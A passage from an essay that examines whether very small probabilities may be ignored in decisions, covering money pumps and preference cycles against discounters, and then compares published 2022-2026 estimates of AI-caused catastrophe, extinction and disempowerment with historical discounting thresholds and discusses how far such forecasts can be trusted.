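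- In the game Leftie, left saves 2 lives, and right starts a series of coin flips that saves 4 lives with probability ½, 8 with probability ¼, 16 with probability ⅛, and so on.
- Rightie uses the same pointer and coin but swaps left and right.

Both games give the same chances of saving each number of lives, so they are equally good. If Leftie is added to each, Leftie plus Leftie saves 4, 8, 16, … lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …. Rightie plus Leftie saves 6, 10, 18, … lives with the same probabilities, which is two more lives in each case. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and puts no limit on value has to give up separability, whether or not they discount.

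Fanatics can fall back on a weaker principle that requires separability only when each gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. They can satisfy this principle, but a discounter who accepts stochastic dominance cannot. Barrett replies that the reason for ignoring distant lives applies equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and that nobody can be certain there were no such gambles in ancient Egypt. This reply greatly weakens Wilkinson's argument but doesn't quite defeat it, because such a discounter violates separability even with only five possible outcomes.

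### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel asks how a discounter should decide which small probabilities to ignore. Discounters who decide by looking at whole outcomes reach fanatical verdicts, while those who look at the difference an act makes end up with cyclic preferences.

In Barrett's example for whole outcomes, a donor chooses between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. A tail discounter picks the charity. But if there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ people will live whatever the donor does, an outcome that good is no longer extreme, so the tail discounter counts the additional 10⁻¹⁸ in full. That addition is worth a billion lives in expectation, so the discounter picks the research, even though its chance of making a difference has not changed.

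For the same reason, tail discounting doesn't dismiss a single contribution to AI safety. A critic who wants to ignore that contribution has to discount small *differences*. Barrett is inclined to do this himself. He compares each option with what would happen anyway and discounts tiny chances of making an enormous difference.

The trouble is that what would happen anyway can change. Suppose someone ignores differences in probability of 5 percentage points or less and can choose between three options:

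- Cold pays $1 million for certain.
- Medium has a 95% chance of paying $1 million, plus a certain $50.
- Hot has a 90% chance of paying $1 million, plus a certain $100.

They start with Cold, ignore the 5-point drop, and pay $10 to move to Medium for the extra $50. They pay another $10 to move to Hot for the same reason. But Cold's chance of the million is 10 points higher than Hot's, which is too much to ignore, so they pay $10 to move back. They now have Cold again and are $30 poorer.

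Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump. The person wants to make each trade, but together the trades are certain to leave them worse off than if they had refused them all.

### Paying for a free box

Kosonen has developed money pumps that also work against people who discount extreme outcomes. In Barrett's simplified version of one, the discounter ignores chances of 5% or less. There are two boxes, and both are "winners" with a probability of 10%.

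| Box | Winners (5%) | Winners (5%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

The discounter ignores both 5% chances in Risky and values it at $20. They value Safe at (0.1 × $1,000) + (0.9 × $10) = $109. If Risky is free and Safe costs $30, they buy Safe.

Then they learn whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has a 50% chance of containing a million dollars, which nobody would ignore, so it is worth $500,000 against $1,000 for Safe. If the boxes are losers, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. Either way, the discounter will pay $5 to swap Safe for Risky, and ends up paying a total of $35 for a box that was free. Someone who also cuts 5% from each end of Safe's probability distribution values it at $65 instead of $109, but makes the same trades.

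A discounter who foresees the swap will avoid it by taking Risky for free at the start, but they can still lose money on a different offer. Suppose they can buy Safe now for $30, or wait until they know whether the boxes are winners and then take either one for free. They know that if they wait, they will choose Risky, which they now value at only $20. So they pay $30 for Safe to stop themselves from choosing Risky later, even though they could have waited and had Safe for free if they could have trusted themselves to take it.

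Discounters could instead make a plan and stick to it. Waiting and then taking Safe costs nothing, so this avoids the loss. But if the boxes turn out to be winners, they have to take $1,000 rather than an even chance of a million. By their own rule, that is now the worse choice, and their only reason to make it is that they planned to. Anyone else caught in a money pump, including a fanatic, can use the same defence, so it gives discounters no advantage.

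The same problem arises with thresholds far below 5%. Suppose a funder ignores chances below one in a million and is planning what to do if a research project reaches its second stage. They could then save 100 people for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10 million. Considering the second stage alone, they prefer the gamble, which saves 10,000 lives in expectation. But the project has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching that stage, so the gamble's overall chance of success is 1 in 2 million. Today the funder ignores that chance and plans to save the 100, knowing that they will want to switch to the gamble if the project reaches the second stage.

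This reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, as long as the alternative outcome is the same in both cases. Kosonen concludes that the money pump based on this violation is a difficult challenge for discounters.

### Tarsney's cycle

Tarsney shows that the problem extends beyond particular discounting rules. He assumes that every outcome could be slightly better and that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one. He proves from these assumptions that anyone who always prefers a large enough certain improvement to a small enough shift in probability has cyclic preferences.

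His proof works for any threshold, but it is easiest to follow with a very high one. Suppose a person ignores any shift in probability of 25% or less when the alternative is a certain extra year of happiness. The table gives the number of happy years in each of four equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
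| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds one year in every state and then takes five years away in a single state. The person ignores that loss because its probability is only 25%, so they prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D. But A guarantees five years and E only four, so they also prefer A to E.

Quantile discounting leads to this kind of cycle. Its defenders can point out that with a realistic threshold the cycle is very long. Someone who ignores differences smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ may have no cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so they are unlikely ever to complete one. Tarsney accepts that this makes the problem less serious but still considers the cycles a serious drawback.

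He doesn't conclude that everyone should be a fanatic, because the argument for that needs stronger and more doubtful assumptions. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked. A person could start by preferring A to E, with no other preferences, and treat each choice as a commitment. They could then trade A for B, B for C and C for D, but they would have to refuse E, because their trades commit them to D being at least as good as A. This person could act for a long time like someone who discounts small probabilities, but they couldn't claim that rationality requires everyone else to discount them too.

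### Small risks that add up

Tarsney connects this cycle to an objection that Lundgren and Stefánsson raised in 2020 against *de minimis* rules. Small probabilities can add up to large ones, so a regulator who ignores every small chance of catastrophe may make catastrophe almost inevitable.

Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a million and approves laboratory experiments that each have a 0.9 in a million chance of starting a deadly pandemic. Although every approval follows the rule, the chance that at least one experiment has started a pandemic is about 59% after a million experiments and about 99% after five million.

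The natural reply is to apply the threshold to the whole programme of experiments. This works for a regulator who knows how many applications to expect, but it again raises the question of which risks to group together. Grouping risks also prevents a critic from dismissing a danger by looking at one decision at a time. If a company makes thousands of small decisions about deploying AI, a regulator should consider their combined risk.

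Monton instead replies that people live only once and not for very long, so an individual may never face enough gambles for the rare outcomes to matter. They can therefore reasonably care about how their own life is likely to go. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices that affect only the person making them. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of a huge number of people, and small risks can add up across them even if no individual takes many.

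### Whether fanaticism is worse

Barrett's main defence of discounting is that fanatics have similar problems and worse ones. They too can fall into a money pump. Suppose a fanatic who values every dollar equally holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. They pay a small fee to exchange it for a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg game whose prizes are all $1 higher. The second game is then played, and their ticket turns out to be worth $17. The fanatic values an unplayed St. Petersburg game above any finite sum, so they will pay any amount to get the first ticket back. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* also counts money pumps among the objections to fanaticism.

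The fanatic can lose far more than the discounter, but only to somebody who can offer a game with unlimited prizes, which nobody can do. Anyone with a million dollars could set up the two boxes to exploit the discounter. But few people discount chances as high as 5%, and those with a threshold of one in a million would seldom meet a money pump either. So these arguments are better evidence that a theory has a flaw than that its followers will lose money.

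A lot therefore depends on how much we should trust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust it. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He argues that if people wrongly treat 1% as zero, their reactions to much smaller probabilities deserve little weight.

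These studies are good evidence against dismissing a 1% risk because it feels negligible, but weaker evidence about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance, which might be negligible even if people are bad at judging 1%. Barrett also says that his objection to fanaticism gets stronger the more he thinks about it, particularly when he considers what it would mean to pursue every tiny chance of infinite value.

People who know these arguments well still disagree. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, while Barrett believes discounting is the better view. Beckstead and Thomas regard all three ways of resolving their paradox as deeply unpalatable. Discounting is therefore a reasonable position, and AI safety advocates who call it irrational claim more than the arguments support.

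But a critic can't treat discounting as common sense either. Someone who wants a government to ignore a probability because it is small has to say whether the rule applies to outcomes or to differences, and why the rule is worth accepting despite its drawbacks.

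## Comparing the threshold with estimates of AI catastrophe

A discounting rule lets a critic ignore a risk only if the risk's probability is below the rule's threshold. Kosonen calls the claim that existential catastrophes fall below the threshold the Low Risks Argument. On this argument, they are so improbable that we should evaluate our options as though none will happen.

### Kosonen's Low Risks Argument

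Kosonen replies that the argument needs a time limit, because humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. She chooses the next hundred years and cites estimates of the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in that time at 1 in 6 from all causes and 1 in 10 from AI alone. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that our civilization had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. For AI, Kosonen also uses a deliberately conservative minimum of 1 in 1,000, the figure on which Shivani's donation is based. She thinks the argument fails because no reasonable threshold would exclude risks this large.

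The Low Risks Argument is stronger for asteroids. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, and Kosonen cites an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an undiscovered one hits the Earth in the next century. If such a collision has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the risk is 1 in 15 billion. Anyone using Borel's threshold of one in a million could ignore that. A critic therefore has to make the argument separately for each danger, and whether it works for AI depends on the estimates of AI risk.

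In Kosonen's view, neither dividing the AI risk into smaller pieces nor switching to tail discounting rescues the argument.

Kosonen's conservative minimum drew on a 2018 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Forecasters have since produced many more estimates.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. It collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel as a whole is not alarmist. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a working paper Narayanan co-authored, reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings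 about imminent superintelligence.

The ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. This covers sudden extinction as well as disasters of this size that most people survive. An AI that took control of the world without killing that many people would not count.

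The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of such a catastrophe caused by AI, both if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. The middle row of the table, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' forecasts without assuming either scenario.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
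|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to introduce protective rules first.

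Superforecasters considered smaller AI disasters slightly more likely than experts did, despite their reputation for being calmer. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

The experts also gave a 10% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, twice their figure for AI alone. Nuclear war and pandemics together account for much of the remainder, so a threshold high enough to exclude AI's 5% would probably exclude them too. A critic who wants a government to prepare for nuclear war but ignore AI catastrophe needs a reason other than low probability.

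The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The institute takes these forecasts seriously in part because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July.

### Whether progress has been slow or rapid

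The slow and rapid scenarios describe the world in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's first results, gives examples of rapid progress: AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In those first results, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving about half for something in between.

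AI has since progressed faster than the panel expected. In its eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast results on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. The benchmark measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

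That is only one benchmark, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

By late 2026, the pace of progress was closer to the rapid scenario than the slow one, although AI still fell short of the best humans at some tasks, particularly physical work. This is a reason to put more weight on the rapid forecasts than the panel did in June, which would move the 5% estimate for 2100 towards 10%. The slow forecasts now look more like a lower limit than a central estimate. However, progress could slow before 2030, so the rapid forecasts may not be the right ones to use.

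### Higher estimates from people who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety usually give higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and all of them ranged from 5% to 95%.

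Someone who thought the danger was negligible would be unlikely to spend a career on it or be invited to such a summit. The absence of answers below 5% is therefore probably due more to who was invited than to the actual risk from AI. Critics of the survey said the invitations favoured one network within AI safety over others, such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

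The respondents also had a different outcome in mind from the panel's. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and noted that the resulting future might not be bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. If every respondent's 25% referred to a takeover, his guess would imply about a 6% chance of extinction.

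Different expectations about timing probably explain some of the remaining gap. The median respondent at the summit gave a 50% chance that AI could do more than 90% of jobs by 2033. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence left out physical work, which should have made the expected date earlier.

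Several prominent researchers gave estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes this alongside the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

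The panel's median estimate was a 2% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that most people could survive. Hubinger thinks a worse outcome is at least five times as likely in less than half the time.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI with human feedback, warned on 10 September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly in the very near term (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He gave no percentage, so a critic can't compare his warning with a threshold, but by "meaningful" he clearly doesn't mean one in a million. Like the summit's question, his warning is about losing control of AI, which people could survive.

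### Surveys with a lower bar for catastrophe

Some high probability estimates are for disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. A severe financial crash could cost that much without killing anyone, so these figures are little help in deciding whether extinction is improbable enough to ignore.

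The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Forty percent gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, and 33% expected AI to escape human control irreversibly within ten years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

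The same survey asked how probable an AI catastrophe would have to be for respondents to stop pushing for American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the probability was at or above that level. This threshold limits how much risk they would accept in return for a benefit, so it differs from a discounting threshold. Someone could set it at 5% while using a discounting threshold of one in a billion.

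### The 2022 tournament

Before the panel began, the best-known estimates came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

The tournament had separate questions on mass death and extinction. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, superforecasters' median estimates were 2.1% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

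So both groups thought extinction was about a fifth or a quarter as likely as mass death. If that ratio still held, the 2026 panel's 5% chance of mass death by 2100 would imply roughly a 1% chance of extinction. This conversion is rough because different people took part and medians for separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other. The change in participants also means that the difference between the AI experts' 12% in 2022 and the panel's 5% in 2026 isn't evidence that experts have become less worried.

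Individual estimates also varied enormously, which the medians don't show. Among the experts and superforecasters who gave an extinction risk above zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Another seven answered zero.

Superforecasters gave much lower figures for 2030. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports medians of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction. The AI experts gave 0.02% for extinction by 2030, 200 times the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters also thought very powerful AI was unlikely to exist by then, and gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say artificial general intelligence had arrived. AI has improved much faster since 2022 than they expected, so that reason for a low estimate is now weaker.

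In a later study, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptical group. Even the sceptics' estimate was 12 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

### People who put the risk below 1 in 10,000

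If a policy removes a hundredth of the risk, its chance of preventing the catastrophe falls below 1 in a million only when the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Few people publicly give estimates that low for this century, but some do.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has declined to give an exact number but has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. That would put the risk below one in a million over a century on Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, which also includes existential catastrophes short of extinction, and below 1 in 15 billion on the narrower estimate Kosonen cites. LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will decide what goals AI systems have. Many safety researchers could accept the first claim but doubt that engineers know how to give an AI the goals they intend.

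In 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. In his published work, he argues against the idea that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, because good ideas get harder to find and a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. The recent pace of progress is some evidence against his view, though a few fast years don't show that the acceleration can continue.

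Another reason for a low estimate applies only to extinction. Kosonen mentions the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who finds it hard to imagine a single sudden disaster that kills everyone, and thinks humanity would probably recover from one that didn't. This helps explain why forecasters think extinction is less likely than mass death. It is a much weaker reason to think permanent disempowerment is unlikely, because disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die.

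Thorstad's number shows where a discounting rule would change a decision. Suppose the $1 billion safety programme from the earlier example reduces a 1 in 5 million risk of extinction by a hundredth. It then has a 1 in 500 million chance of preventing extinction. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the programme saves 16 lives in expectation, at more than $60 million each. A government would reject it on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, without a rule about small probabilities.

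With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the same programme saves 200,000 lives in expectation at $5,000 each, nearly as cheap as saving lives with mosquito nets. The case for the programme then depends entirely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future people. People worried about fanaticism want to block this argument, and a threshold of one in a million would do so.

### The estimates against the thresholds

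The table compares each estimate with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the chance that a policy removing a hundredth of the risk would prevent the outcome. Someone who uses a threshold of one in a million for policies would ignore any policy whose figure in that column is below 1.

| Outcome | Who gave the estimate, and for what date | Probability | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 | Policy's chance of preventing it, per million |
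|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death (over 10% of people) | Panel experts, 2026: by 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | 8 | 8 |
| | Panel experts, 2026: by 2100, slow progress | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| | Panel experts, 2026: by 2100, no scenario | 5% | 500 | 500 |
| | Panel experts, 2026: by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | Four AI models, 2026: by 2100 | 12.3% | 1,230 | 1,230 |
| | Superforecasters, 2022: by 2030 | 0.01% | 1 | 1 |
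| | Superforecasters, 2022: by 2100 | 2.1% | 210 | 210 |
| | AI experts, 2022: by 2100 | 12% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022: by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Superforecasters, 2022: by 2100 | 0.38% | 38 | 38 |
| | AI experts, 2022: by 2100 | 3% | 300 | 300 |
| | Hubinger, 2026: within a decade | Over 10% | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Existential catastrophe | Thorstad, 2021: by 2070 | 0.00002% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
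| | Sceptical group in the 22-person study: by 2100 | 0.12% | 12 | 12 |
| | Concerned group in the 22-person study: by 2100 | 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI safety leaders, 2026: by 2100 | 25% | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Every group's median estimate for the catastrophe itself by 2100 is at least 12 times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the historical proposals. A critic who wants to ignore the panel's 5% needs a threshold above 5%, and would then have to ignore serious risks in surgery too. Only Thorstad's estimate and the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of extinction by 2030 are below Buffon's threshold. Monton's threshold, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, is too low to justify ignoring even Thorstad's estimate.

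Buffon's threshold was for a single day, so these comparisons arguably mix up periods. But if someone may ignore any daily risk below 1 in 10,000, they may ignore a daily risk of global catastrophe just under that level, even though it would add up to about 93% between mid-2026 and the end of 2100.

The Health and Safety Executive's threshold is for one person's risk of death in a year, so the panel's figures need converting. The lowest is a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the catastrophe killed only 10% of people, an average person's risk of dying in it would be 0.0008 × 0.1, or 80 in a million over about four and a half years. That is roughly 18 in a million per year, 18 times the level the regulator treats as negligible.

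The choice of threshold matters more for a policy. With a threshold of one in a million, the programme passes under every group's estimate for 2100. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 100 in the last column. It passes under all of the panel's estimates for 2100, but fails under the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction and the sceptical group's 0.12%. A critic who accepts either of those lower estimates and applies Buffon's threshold to policies therefore has a consistent reason to ignore this programme, though a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would pass under both.

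Each of the programme's 10,000 equal contributors has a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing the catastrophe at the panel's 5% estimate, and a 1 in 4 million chance at the safety leaders' 25%. Even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, each contributor's chance would only just reach one in a million. So on any of these estimates, a donor who judges their contribution alone is relying on the kind of tiny probability that worries opponents of fanaticism, while a government judging the whole programme usually isn't.

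## Deciding what to do when the estimates cannot be trusted

Comparing estimates with thresholds makes sense only if the estimates are reasonably reliable. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record, but they think people forecasting this risk have none of these.

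### No past cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer picks, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

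A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a human-level system would need about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less reliable than the basis for the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a system.

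The remaining basis for estimates is personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants' reasons included the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust these hunches more than anyone else's.

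### Two forecasters and a hundred million forecasts

A track record could show whose hunches to trust, but skill in one field may not carry over to another. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record reveals little about how well someone judges rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%.

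Forecasters commonly use two scores:

- The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better.

Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.1% doesn't happen. F, which forecast 0.1%, gets a Brier score of 0.001² = 0.000001, and G, which forecast 1%, gets 0.01² = 0.0001. Luck on other events outweighs this tiny gap, because F and G follow different rules for only about one event in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, from 1/0.01⁴ and 1/0.01⁶.

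The number of forecasts needed is so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their luck would mostly cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough on either score. Only about 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1%, and a determined tournament organiser could write that many questions. But the organiser couldn't find 1,000 events similar to AI extinction, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

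Results from the 2022 tournament support Narayanan and Kapoor on this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to be settled had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. But the results also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who must use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

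### Speculative risk and asteroid YR4

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true level may be zero and further evidence could show whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, so more research won't remove much of it.

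Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024 and thought might hit the Earth in 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a local area. The estimated chance of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and soon to 0.004%.

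ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that such a rise and fall is normal. If an asteroid could pass through any of 100 equally likely places and the Earth is in one of them, the chance of impact is 1%. If observations then rule out 70 of the other places, the chance rises to 1 in 30, about 3.3%. One more observation may rule out the Earth's place too, and the chance falls to zero.

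The astronomers took the risk seriously even though they knew the true risk might well be zero. When the estimate passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Observatories kept tracking the asteroid, and NASA arranged to use the James Webb Space Telescope. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that Webb's observations from February 2026 rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

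The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, rejects the category of speculative risks. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that someone with perfect foresight would put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too, and that unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could greatly change a forecast. It also argues that some systemic harms are speculative by the same standard, since nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, for example, or can be sure that AI will damage it.

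The two kinds of risk seem to differ only in degree, but the distinction can still be useful. A few weeks of telescope time settled the question about YR4, but nothing similar could settle whether there will be a nuclear war.

The AI Futures Project also objects that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to treat it as absent. Its example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people correctly expected the virus to keep spreading exponentially, while others thought that forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions. One case chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when the feared disaster didn't happen. It also takes Narayanan and Kapoor to be advising policymakers not to focus on speculative risks, which they never quite say. They want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a main goal of AI policy.

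### What a possible zero does to the probability

Suppose there is an even chance that the true risk of an AI catastrophe is zero and an even chance that it is 10%. The overall probability is (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.05, or 5%. No proposed threshold would exclude a risk that large. To get below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a person would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the true risk was zero, and to get below one in a million, more than 99.999% sure.

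Narayanan and Kapoor might call the 5% inflated. They argue that unsure forecasters have an incentive to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, which is 5% in this example and is also the right number for calculating expected value.

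The possibility that the true probability is zero affects how a government should respond to a 5% estimate. Suppose a disaster would cost $2 trillion and the government could prevent it by spending $60 billion. At 5%, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. If the 5% is pure chance, like the roll of a 20-sided die, the government gains nothing by waiting.

If instead the true risk is either zero or 10%, and a study could show which, the government could wait for the result. Half the time it would learn that there was no danger and save the $60 billion. Its average spending on precautions would fall to $30 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for the study. The study might finish too late to help, but in this example waiting is still better unless the chance of that is above about 43%.

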